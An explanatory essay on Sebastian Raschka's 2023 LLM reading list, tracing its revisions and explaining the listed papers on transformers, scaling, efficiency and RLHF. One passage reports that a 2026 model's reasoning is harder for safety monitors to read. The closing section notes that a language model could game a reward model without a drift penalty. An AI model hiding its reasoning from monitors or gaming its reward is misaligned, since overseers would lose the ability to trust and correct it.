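# Sebastian Raschka's 2023 reading list "Understanding Large Language Models"

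## How the list was made and revised in 2023

*Understanding Large Language Models* is machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's reading list of research papers for people starting to work on the technology behind ChatGPT. He posted it on his blog in February 2023, then published an enlarged version in his newsletter, Ahead of AI, dated 16 April 2023 in the newsletter's archive. He kept changing both versions afterwards, so neither page now matches its date. Anyone who wants to know which papers he recommended in early 2023 has to reconstruct the first version.

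Raschka describes himself in *About the Ahead of AI Magazine* as a research engineer working on large language models, with over a decade of experience in artificial intelligence. He was previously a statistics professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a senior engineer at Lightning AI, which makes software for training neural networks. He also wrote the textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*.

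OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the second week of February 2023, Microsoft had announced a version of its search engine Bing that used the same technology, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Both announcements led the news in Towards AI's weekly round-up, *This AI newsletter is all you need #34* (2023), last updated on 15 February. Towards AI put Raschka's list first among the week's recommended reading in the same issue, so the list was online by mid-February.

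A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or next tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion of them. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model for a particular task or way of behaving. The list gives a separate place to one kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against a score learned from people's preferences between its answers.

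### The rules

Raschka sets out his rules in the opening lines of the blog version of *Understanding Large Language Models*. He wanted "a short reading list" for "machine learning researchers and practitioners getting started", to be read "mostly chronologically", and he was "entirely focusing on academic research papers". In the conclusion he adds that he tried to keep it "nice and concise". The newsletter version uses the same wording for all of these statements.

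These rules concern form and audience, and Raschka makes only scattered remarks about how he chose the papers themselves. He introduces the papers on efficiency as ones he "found particularly interesting and worth reading". He includes FlashAttention, a faster way of computing a transformer's central operation, because it is the mechanism of its kind that he had "seen most often referenced lately". The selection therefore rested on one well-placed reader's judgment of what was important and what people were currently citing. He does not claim to have searched the literature systematically, and such a search would be unusual for a list of ten papers.

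Before the first paper he names some resources that fall outside his own rule:

- *The Illustrated Transformer*, Jay Alammar's explanation of the design in pictures
- a more technical blog article by Lilian Weng on the family of transformer models
- Xavier Amatriain's catalogue and family tree of the major transformers
- nanoGPT, a small program by Andrej Karpathy that implements a generative language model for teaching purposes
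- Raschka's own lecture series and a chapter of his machine learning book

These are probably a better place for beginners to start, since most of the papers assume the reader already knows how neural networks work. Raschka calls them useful but doesn't advise reading them before the papers.

He also describes the list as "an extended version of my comment yesterday". Searches for that comment found nothing, so it is unknown where he made it and how many of the papers it contained.

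### Three states of the text

The best evidence for the February list is a Chinese translation published by the Swarma Club, a Chinese study community for complexity science. It appeared with an advertisement for an online reading group on ChatGPT that was to start on 3 March 2023, so it probably dates from late February or the first days of March. The translation lists ten numbered papers in three groups, then three more on RLHF. It is not word for word (it omits the remark about yesterday's comment, for example), so it could also have omitted a paper. But the count matches the conclusion of both English texts, where Raschka still describes his list as "the top-10 papers (plus 3 bonus papers on RLHF)". It therefore seems safe to treat these thirteen papers as the original set.

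Neither English page has thirteen entries now.

| | February list | Blog page today | Newsletter version today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tasks | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Scaling and efficiency | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Alignment | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Separate papers on RLHF | 3 | 5 | none; a link instead |
| Numbered entries | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Different papers | 13 | 15 | 19 |

"Alignment" is Raschka's heading for the training that steers a model toward intended goals, after pretraining has made it capable.

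The changes to the blog page are small. Raschka added one survey to the group on scaling and efficiency. He also added *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models, to the RLHF group. The other new entry comes from a change in numbering. In the Chinese translation, the RLHF group ends with an unnumbered note comparing the last paper with InstructGPT, the OpenAI paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which is already number nine in that version. On today's blog page, the note is a separate numbered entry, so InstructGPT appears twice, as number ten and number sixteen, and the sixteen entries cover fifteen papers.

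The newsletter version keeps all ten main papers and adds nine. Four of the nine were added to the group on architecture. Xiong and colleagues (2020) examine where in a transformer to put layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 paper describes a neural network that learns to program the weights of a second network. Howard and Ruder's 2018 ULMFiT paper applies pretraining and fine-tuning to an older type of language model. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice*, a 2023 survey by Yang, Jin and colleagues, is a guide for people who use language models. It covers the main types of model, their data, and the tasks for which they do and do not work well.

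The group on scaling and efficiency also gained four:

- LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model cheaply by learning a compact description of the change to its parameters
- a survey of such cheap methods, the same one that Raschka added to the blog page
- the paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters
- the paper on Pythia, a set of open models built for studying how language models develop during training

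The ninth addition, under alignment, is Self-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model generates most of its own training instructions. Raschka also added two models, UL2 and BLOOMZ, to the unnumbered suggestions for further reading.

The newsletter version drops the separate group on reinforcement learning. In February, that group consisted of a 2016 paper on training game-playing and similar systems, the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimization (the algorithm that InstructGPT uses), and *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. The newsletter version replaces them with a link to Raschka's later article, *LLM Training: RLHF and Its Alternatives*, which he recommends for additional explanations and for papers on the algorithm.

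Raschka gives reasons for some additions. He calls LoRA "both an elegant and very general method". He recommends Schmidhuber's paper to "those interested in historical tidbits" and finds ULMFiT interesting from a historical perspective too. He says the survey by Yang and colleagues "is not a research paper but probably the best general architecture survey to date", openly making an exception to his own rule. He does not explain why the main list grew from ten papers to nineteen or why he removed the separate reinforcement learning papers. A plausible inference from comparing the versions is that the newsletter version turned from a short list into a small annotated course, and that he saw no need to keep an introduction to RLHF in it once he had written a longer one.

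### When the changes happened

Neither page has a log of changes, but some of the papers are newer than the dates given above them. Almost all the papers are on arXiv, a public server for research papers, which records the day each one was submitted.

The clearest example of a later addition to the blog page is the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin et al., 2023), which reviews methods that fine-tune a large model by training only a small set of parameters. Lialin and two co-authors submitted it on 28 March 2023, so Raschka must have edited the page at the end of March or later, although the page's suggested citation still gives the date as February 2023. He also misdates the paper to 2022.

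The newsletter version is dated 16 April but includes two papers that appeared later. Yang and colleagues submitted their survey on 26 April, and *ResiDual* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed two days later. *ResiDual*, which Raschka mentions under layer normalization, proposes a transformer that combines the two usual positions of the normalization step. Raschka calls it "a new paper" whose practical use "remains to be seen", so he probably wrote that passage within weeks of its appearance.

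A third sign of a later edit is the reading list's link to an article on RLHF. Ahead of AI's *Sitemap* for 2023, which lists posts from newest to oldest, has sixteen other posts between that article and the reading list, so the link must have been added months after the text around it was written. This doesn't show whether the April text still had the separate reinforcement learning papers, which may have stayed until the article was ready.

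The sixth post after the reading list in the same index is about variants of layer normalization in the first transformer paper and, in the words of its title, "Other Interesting Historical Tidbits About LLMs". The title fits three of the additions: the paper on layer normalization, Schmidhuber's paper and ULMFiT. Raschka may well have written about them there before adding them to the list. If so, the version that subscribers received on 16 April had at most fifteen of today's nineteen entries. Otherwise, it had at most eighteen, because the survey by Yang and colleagues did not yet exist.

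### What the additions did to the order

"Mostly chronologically" was a fair description of the order of the ten papers on the February list. They are in order of year, even across the three groups: one from 2014, one from 2017, two from 2018, one from 2019 and five from 2022. They are not always in order of month. The paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, from March 2022, comes after *Cramming*, a December 2022 paper on training a language model in one day.

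The newsletter version follows chronological order less closely. The years in its first group run 2014, 2017, 2020, 1991, 2018, 2018, 2018, 2019, 2023, and in the second group LoRA (2021) follows two papers from 2022. Most of the new entries sit next to the paper they comment on. The one on layer normalization comes straight after the original transformer paper because it deals with a discrepancy between a figure in that paper and the code released with it. Schmidhuber's comes next as a forerunner of the same design. Each placement makes sense on its own, but someone who reads in the given order goes through a technical dispute from 2020 and a paper from 1991 before reaching BERT and GPT, the two 2018 models that show what people did with the transformer. The February order is easier for newcomers to follow, and they can read the 2020 and 1991 papers later.

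Some of the years printed in the list differ from the year the paper first appeared online. Raschka dates both *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* and the Gopher paper to 2022, but their first versions went online in September 2020 and December 2021. He may have taken the year from a later revision of each paper. That cannot explain why he dates the Lialin paper to 2022, since its first version is from 2023.

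### Slips and corrections

Some sentences no longer match the revised text. Raschka's conclusion still refers to ten papers and three bonus papers, but the list now has sixteen entries on the blog and nineteen in the newsletter. The newsletter version, which came two months after the blog post, still says that he made a comment "yesterday". A postscript on the blog page directs readers to "an extended version of this original list", although the list below it is no longer the original one.

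On the blog page, Raschka mistakenly says that BERT, a 2018 Google model, "remains an influential decoder-style architecture". BERT uses only the original transformer's encoder, which reads a whole text at once, and not its decoder, which writes one token after another. Raschka plainly knew this, since he assigns BERT to the encoders two entries later. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments under the newsletter version, where Raschka now calls BERT "the most influential encoder-style architecture". Another reader noticed "Rngage" for "Engage" in the title of a paper under further reading, and he corrected that in the newsletter too. Both errors are still on the blog page, although he has added papers and the postscript to it since 2023.

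The error about BERT carried over into the Chinese translation. The Swarma Club's translator evidently tried to make sense of Raschka's sentence and described next-sentence prediction, an exercise used in training BERT, as an important pretraining task based on the decoder. In the following entry, GPT's next-word prediction was also translated as next-sentence prediction, which would have given a beginner the wrong idea of how GPT learns. The first error comes from Raschka's wording, while the second seems to be the translator's own, perhaps encouraged by the first.

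## How the list tells the history of the transformer

In order of date, most of Raschka's nine architecture papers trace the transformer's development. Researchers first added attention to an older kind of network to fix a weakness in machine translation. Three years later, others dropped the older network and kept attention. Researchers then developed language models from each half of the new design. Two papers Raschka added later, on normalization and on fast weights, complicate this account.

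### Attention as a repair

In 2014 a typical neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and stores what it has read in a hidden state, a vector (list of numbers) that it updates at every step. The encoder turned the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one, and translations got worse as sentences got longer.

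*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a translation system that keeps one vector for every source word. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network scores each source vector against the decoder's current state. The system converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the vectors, so every word of the translation gets its own summary of the source. The scoring network is trained with the rest of the system, without anyone marking which French word matches which English one. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it gave "Area" the largest weight for "zone", then "Economic" and "European" for the two adjectives that followed.

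Attention raised the system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75, a large gain. Quality also held up on sentences of fifty words or more. The conventional translation program Moses still did better on the full test, with 33.30, and the new system overtook it only after longer training and only on sentences without unknown words. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* again introduces attention through the bottleneck in translation.

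### The 2017 transformer

A recurrent network can't process the tenth word before it has finished the ninth, which makes training slow. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence and let the tokens of a text attend to one another directly. Their central formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information relevant to a token, the key is matched against queries, and the value holds the information the token contributes. Q, K and V are matrices of these vectors, with one row per token. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each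 result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives the weighted averages of the values.

With one query, (1, 0), and two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), d = 2 and the dot products are 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.71 and 0, and raising e to these powers gives about 2.03 and 1. The weights are therefore about 0.67 and 0.33. If the two values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is about (6.7, 3.3).

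The division by √d matters more in larger models. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so without the division, typical scores would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. The softmax's gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters, would then be extremely small.

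The transformer's encoder and decoder have six layers each. Each layer runs eight of these attention operations in parallel, then passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. Because a weighted average ignores word order, the model adds a code for each token's position. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and the model can't copy the word it is supposed to predict. The decoder also attends to the encoder's output, much as in the 2014 system.

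The larger version of the original transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over 2 points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. A text of n tokens needs n² attention scores, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work, a drawback that comes up again later.

### BERT, GPT and BART

After 2017, in Raschka's telling, research "started to bifurcate": encoders for predictive tasks such as classification, decoders for producing text. Both branches combine pretraining with fine-tuning, a recipe for which he credits ULMFiT, the method that Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, introduced. It has three stages:

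1. Train a language model on general text, in this case 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue training it on text from the target task, such as film reviews.
3. Train a classifier on labeled examples, starting with the last layer and releasing one more layer at a time so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

"Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification" used a recurrent network without attention. With 100 labeled film reviews and 50,000 unlabeled ones, the network matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labeled reviews.

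Raschka writes that the paper "effectively proposed" this approach, which is a little generous because Howard and Ruder credit Dai and Le (2015) with first fine-tuning a language model. They present their own contribution as making it work without millions of documents from the target field. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first GPT, cites both papers as the closest earlier work but skips the second stage. Raschka notes that developers of transformers don't usually unfreeze layers gradually either.

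The first GPT is a 12-layer decoder without the part that attends to an encoder. Radford and colleagues trained it on over 7,000 unpublished books to predict each token from the ones before it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the encoder, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Next-token prediction would be trivial there because the model could attend to the next token, so Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals.

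Raschka puts BERT before GPT, although GPT came first and Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to match its size. They call the two nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention mask. The two branches were also closer in purpose than his division suggests. Radford and colleagues fine-tuned GPT for classification, question answering and similar tasks. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE benchmark and GPT 75.1, but BERT's training data also included Wikipedia, so the gap can't be attributed to the mask alone.

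Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) recombined the encoder and decoder in *BART*. The encoder reads a damaged text, such as one with a single mask in place of several words, and the decoder reconstructs the original. They also retrained the rival methods on identical data at a comparable size, which makes their experiment a better test of the split between encoder and decoder models than the original papers. F1 measures how well an answer matches the correct one, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a human-written text, so lower is better.

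| Training exercise | Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | Summarizing news (perplexity) | Answering open questions at length (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token, as in GPT | 76.7 | 7.00 | 21.40 |
| Fill in masked tokens, as in BERT | 90.0 | 7.87 | 24.77 |
| Restore missing passages, as in BART | 90.8 | 6.61 | 24.26 |

On the first two tasks, BART gets what Raschka calls the best of both worlds. On the third, plain next-token prediction performs best, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output. Many chatbot requests also constrain the output only loosely. This small experiment can't by itself explain why decoders later became dominant, but its result is consistent with that shift.

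### Before or after the block

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Transformers also add each block's input back to its output. If x is the input and F the block (attention or the feed-forward network), there are two ways to combine these steps:

- Post-LN: LayerNorm(x + F(x))
- Pre-LN: x + F(LayerNorm(x))

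The 2017 paper gives Post-LN in both its figure and its text, while the later code, as Raschka notes, uses Pre-LN by default.

In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues studied the gradients at the start of training. For a model with L layers and vectors of d entries, they proved that the last layer's gradient is at most of order d√(ln d) with Post-LN, regardless of depth. With Pre-LN, the bound is d√(ln d / L), which shrinks as layers are added. The proof assumes a simplified transformer, but their measurements on real ones followed the same pattern.

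Large gradients make large training steps risky. Developers of Post-LN models therefore use a warm-up, a period in which the step size rises slowly from almost zero. When Xiong and colleagues left out the warm-up on a German-to-English translation task, the BLEU score fell from about 34 to 8.45. A Pre-LN model reached about 34 without warm-up, and after nine passes through the data it nearly matched the Post-LN model's result after fifteen.

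*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) covers later work by researchers who doubted that gradients were the direct cause. They blamed Post-LN's heavier dependence on what each block adds, which magnifies the effect of small changes in the parameters. A Post-LN model that corrected this problem outperformed Pre-LN. Raschka reports that many designs adopted Pre-LN but warns of "representation collapse", in which the deeper layers produce nearly the same output. A lemma in Xiong and colleagues' proof makes this plausible, because it shows that with Pre-LN the size of x keeps growing with depth, so each further block changes it by a smaller fraction.

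### Fast weights and linear attention

Schmidhuber's 1991 paper describes two networks. The first learns slowly, by gradient descent, and changes the weights of the second, fast network while the second is in use. Each change is an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of another. In today's terms, the two vectors are a value v and a key k, and the change is vkᵀ.

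The link to transformers takes two lines of algebra. Without softmax and the scaling, the output of attention for a query q is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀq = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The second step works because q is the same in every term. On the left, the model must store every key and value and compare each key with the query. On the right, it stores one matrix W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, adds vkᵀ to it for each new token, and multiplies it by the query. W is the fast network's weight matrix, and it stays the same size however long the text gets. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used this reordering, with an extra function applied to queries and keys, to make computation grow with n instead of n². They measured speeds up to 4,000 times higher on very long sequences. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast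 Weight Programmers* (2021) made the equivalence with the networks of the early 1990s explicit.

The equivalence holds for this "linear attention" but not for the attention of 2017, which uses softmax. Softmax acts on all the scores together, so q can no longer be moved out of the sum. Dropping softmax makes it harder to separate overlapping keys. If the second key in the earlier example were (0.6, 0.8), linear attention would always mix the two values in the ratio 1 to 0.6, and a longer query would only make the output bigger. With softmax, a query of (10, 0) mixes them at about 17 to 1, so a transformer can learn to pick out one token among many similar ones.

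Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, also conclude that without softmax, a store of keys and values that grows forever is no more powerful than a fixed-size matrix. They write that plain linear transformers perform well below ordinary ones in practice, whereas Katharopoulos and colleagues had described their own results as similar. Raschka recommends the 1991 paper as an early approach "fundamentally similar to modern transformers". That is fair as a description of how the approach stores information, but the formal link came decades later and leaves out softmax, which makes ordinary attention so good at retrieval.

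### What the nine papers leave out

The largest gap in the list is between GPT and ChatGPT. The model in the 2018 paper needs labeled examples and another round of fine-tuning for every new task, while people using ChatGPT just type a request. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers cover the step in between, in which a larger model of the same kind performs a task from a description or a few examples in its input. Raschka mentions both only as follow-up reading under the first GPT, although the InstructGPT paper later in the list starts from GPT-3. A newcomer who reads only the numbered entries learns how these models work but not why people stopped fine-tuning them for each task. GPT-3 seems to deserve a place more than BART does.

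The absence of T5, a Google model from 2019 that turns every task into producing text from text, matters less, since BART already represents the combined design. The absence of mixture-of-experts models is more serious for today's readers. These models replace a layer's single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token, because the router uses 11 of 512 experts, according to 01.me (2025). Someone who has read only Raschka's entries would assume that the model uses all 80 billion for every token. The idea predates 2023, since Vaswani and colleagues had already compared the transformer with a mixture-of-experts translation system. But the omission did less harm in 2023, because GPT-3 and most of the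 other well-known models of the time used all their parameters for every token.

The list is short enough to finish. Each of the five architecture papers in the February list adds one main idea to the paper before it, and a beginner can keep all five in mind at once. The GPT-3 paper alone runs to 75 pages, most of them test results. Readers can find the models that have no entry of their own through the ninth entry, the survey by Yang and colleagues.

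### The same story in late 2026

The decoder branch became dominant. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, a late 2025 article in Ahead of AI, Raschka listed twelve notable families of open models from the preceding year, including DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 and Qwen3, all of them decoder-style transformers. He put GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 in the same category, and still called such models his "go-to" for anyone building applications or trying out new algorithms.

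Attention is the part of open models that has changed most visibly. Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory for very long texts. Several developers now use linear attention in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Qwen3-Next has three linear layers for every ordinary one, and Raschka shows the same pattern in its successor Qwen3.5, whose 60-layer version repeats this group of four layers 15 times. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses linear attention in 20 of its 27 layers.

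The linear layers in the Qwen models, called Gated DeltaNet, improve on the plain sum of outer products. They first check what the matrix already returns for a new key and then write only the difference:

new W = λW + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

λ controls how quickly old contents fade, and η sets how strongly the new value is written. With the original keys and values from the worked example, W returns (10, 0) for the key (1, 0). Suppose a new token has the same key and the value (4, 0). Plain addition would make W return (14, 0), the sum of the old and new values. With the corrected rule, and λ and η both set to 1, W returns (4, 0). Irie and Gershman classify Gated DeltaNet and the popular Mamba2 design as fast weight programmers. Raschka added the 1991 paper as a historical extra, but it is now useful preparation for reading about current models.

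It is less clear how far this will go. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, from 2026, describes hybrids as a trend that developers everywhere seem to be adopting at once. But the Chinese company MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model, reporting that linear attention had lost accuracy on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Raschka sums up the trade-off as linear growth in computation in exchange for a tighter limit on memory. All these hybrids keep some ordinary attention layers, which suggests their developers still need softmax for exact retrieval.

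The other recent departure is the looped transformer, which passes a text through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs the whole stack twice. Raschka explains that this gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with about half the layer parameters, but doesn't reduce computation or the number of stored keys and values. In a short post he traced the idea to a 2025 paper, *Mixture-of-Recursions*; his longer article of September 2026 traces it to *Universal Transformers* (2018). The best evidence he cites for looping is SMELT, a September 2026 study. SMELT compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token and number of parameters, and estimated that the looped ones need 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same error.

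The subject became news because of GPT-6 Astra. About two days before OpenAI released the model, The Information reported that it used looping and that the technique hid some or all of the model's reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit that statement equally well.

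OpenAI has confirmed part of the concern about Astra's reasoning, but not the reported cause. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mainly because it is shorter and less informative. Pachocki described such monitoring as fragile and getting worse, for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. Raschka agrees that looping is probably not the cause, since repeated layers add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. He thinks it "highly likely" that Astra uses some form of looping, but attributes most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

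## What the list says about scale, efficiency and alignment

The other ten papers in the newsletter version are more about training and running language models than designing them. Raschka calls the first group "Scaling Laws and Improving Efficiency". A scaling law is an empirical rule for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. The Chinchilla paper is the only one on the list devoted to working out such a law, and Raschka's summary leaves out the most informative comparison.

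### Chinchilla and its computation budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues looked for the best balance by training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they set nine fixed amounts of computation, trained models of several sizes with each amount, and looked for the size with the lowest error.

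All three analyses in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer should make each about 3.2 times as large (√10). For the same increase, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and the training data only 1.8 times.

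A common estimate of the computation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

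| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.88 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

In a controlled comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The table's compute estimates for the two models differ by 17%, but the formula is rough, and a fuller count by Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher at 6.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

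They also fitted a formula for the error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict text. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, and for Chinchilla 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Shrinking the model raised the error by about 0.03, while the extra text lowered it by about 0.09.

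Raschka compares Chinchilla with GPT-3 and attributes Chinchilla's better performance, at less than half the size, to training on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. But training Chinchilla took nearly 1.9 times as much computation, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a better balance between model size and training data and how much came from the extra computation. The MMLU scores also suggest that the number of tokens explains only part of the 23.7-point gap. Gopher was trained on as many tokens as GPT-3 but scored 16.1 points higher, only 7.6 points below Chinchilla. Raschka could have made the better comparison with Gopher, which the newsletter version lists just before Chinchilla.

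Some of those 7.6 points may have other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the numerical precision, the tokenizer and the mix of training text. The first two changes clearly helped on their own in a test on a model with 680 million parameters. The team also had only two comparable large-scale training runs. The evidence for the rule comes as much from the 400 smaller runs as from Chinchilla itself.

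Raschka calls the result "the linear scaling law", which a beginner could easily misread, because only the relation between model size and the amount of training data is linear. The error falls more and more slowly as models grow. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second of its three terms by about a fifth and leaves the other two unchanged.

The heading mentions scaling laws, but the list omits the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. That paper showed a predictable relation between model size and error over many orders of magnitude, and developers responded by training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. A newcomer who starts with Chinchilla learns that large models were "significantly undertrained" but not why capable teams had trained them that way. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule,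 which reduces the size of a model's updates during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so results taken partway through came from models whose updates were still too large, which made short training look worse than it was.

Developers now often depart from Chinchilla's ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing error on a fixed training budget. That calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can train a small model on far more data than the ratio suggests and spend less on every answer. The method of weighing size against data has therefore remained more useful than the specific ratio.

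### Cheaper fine-tuning, faster attention and small-scale research

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, so each new task for GPT-3 would need its own set of 175 billion numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the pretrained parameters alone and learn a compact correction. If W₀ is one of the model's matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 entries and A has 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. The product BA is as large as W₀, but each of its columns is a mixture of the same eight columns. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis is that adapting a pretrained model to a task needs only a few such directions of change.

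For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use in training fell by less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen model still has to be in memory. Quality didn't suffer. On the GLUE benchmark, a BERT-type model averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. A developer can add BA to W₀ after training, so the model runs as fast as before. These results support Raschka's description of LoRA as elegant and general.

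A text of n tokens needs n² attention scores. A standard program writes all of them to the GPU's large but slow memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) instead computes them block by block in the small, fast memory on the chip, keeping running totals for the softmax. In a test on GPT-2, it did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The attention formula and its result stay the same, although Raschka introduces the paper with a remark about "replacing" the original mechanism. The amount of computation also still grows with n², as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes.

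In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) trained a BERT-style model from scratch on one GPU in one day, using roughly 1/50 to 1/140 of the original BERT's computation, and came close to its performance. Changing the type or size of the transformer made little difference to the final error. Smaller models processed more text in the day but learned less from each token.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with 154 checkpoints saved during each model's training. All the models were trained on public data in the same order, so researchers can connect a change in behavior to the text the model was trained on just before. One early finding was that a passage's position in the training data does not affect how likely a model is to memorize it.

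Cramming and Pythia both used FlashAttention, which supports Raschka's impression that people were citing it widely. They are also the most useful entries for a reader without a large budget, because Cramming gives a training recipe and Pythia provides models to experiment on.

### Three papers on fine-tuning for behavior

A pretrained model continues text, and a request followed by a useful answer is only one possible continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

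1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

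The reward model's scores are used to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the third step, the team subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted too far from its state after the first step. Without this penalty, the language model could produce answers that score well only because the reward model scores them too highly.

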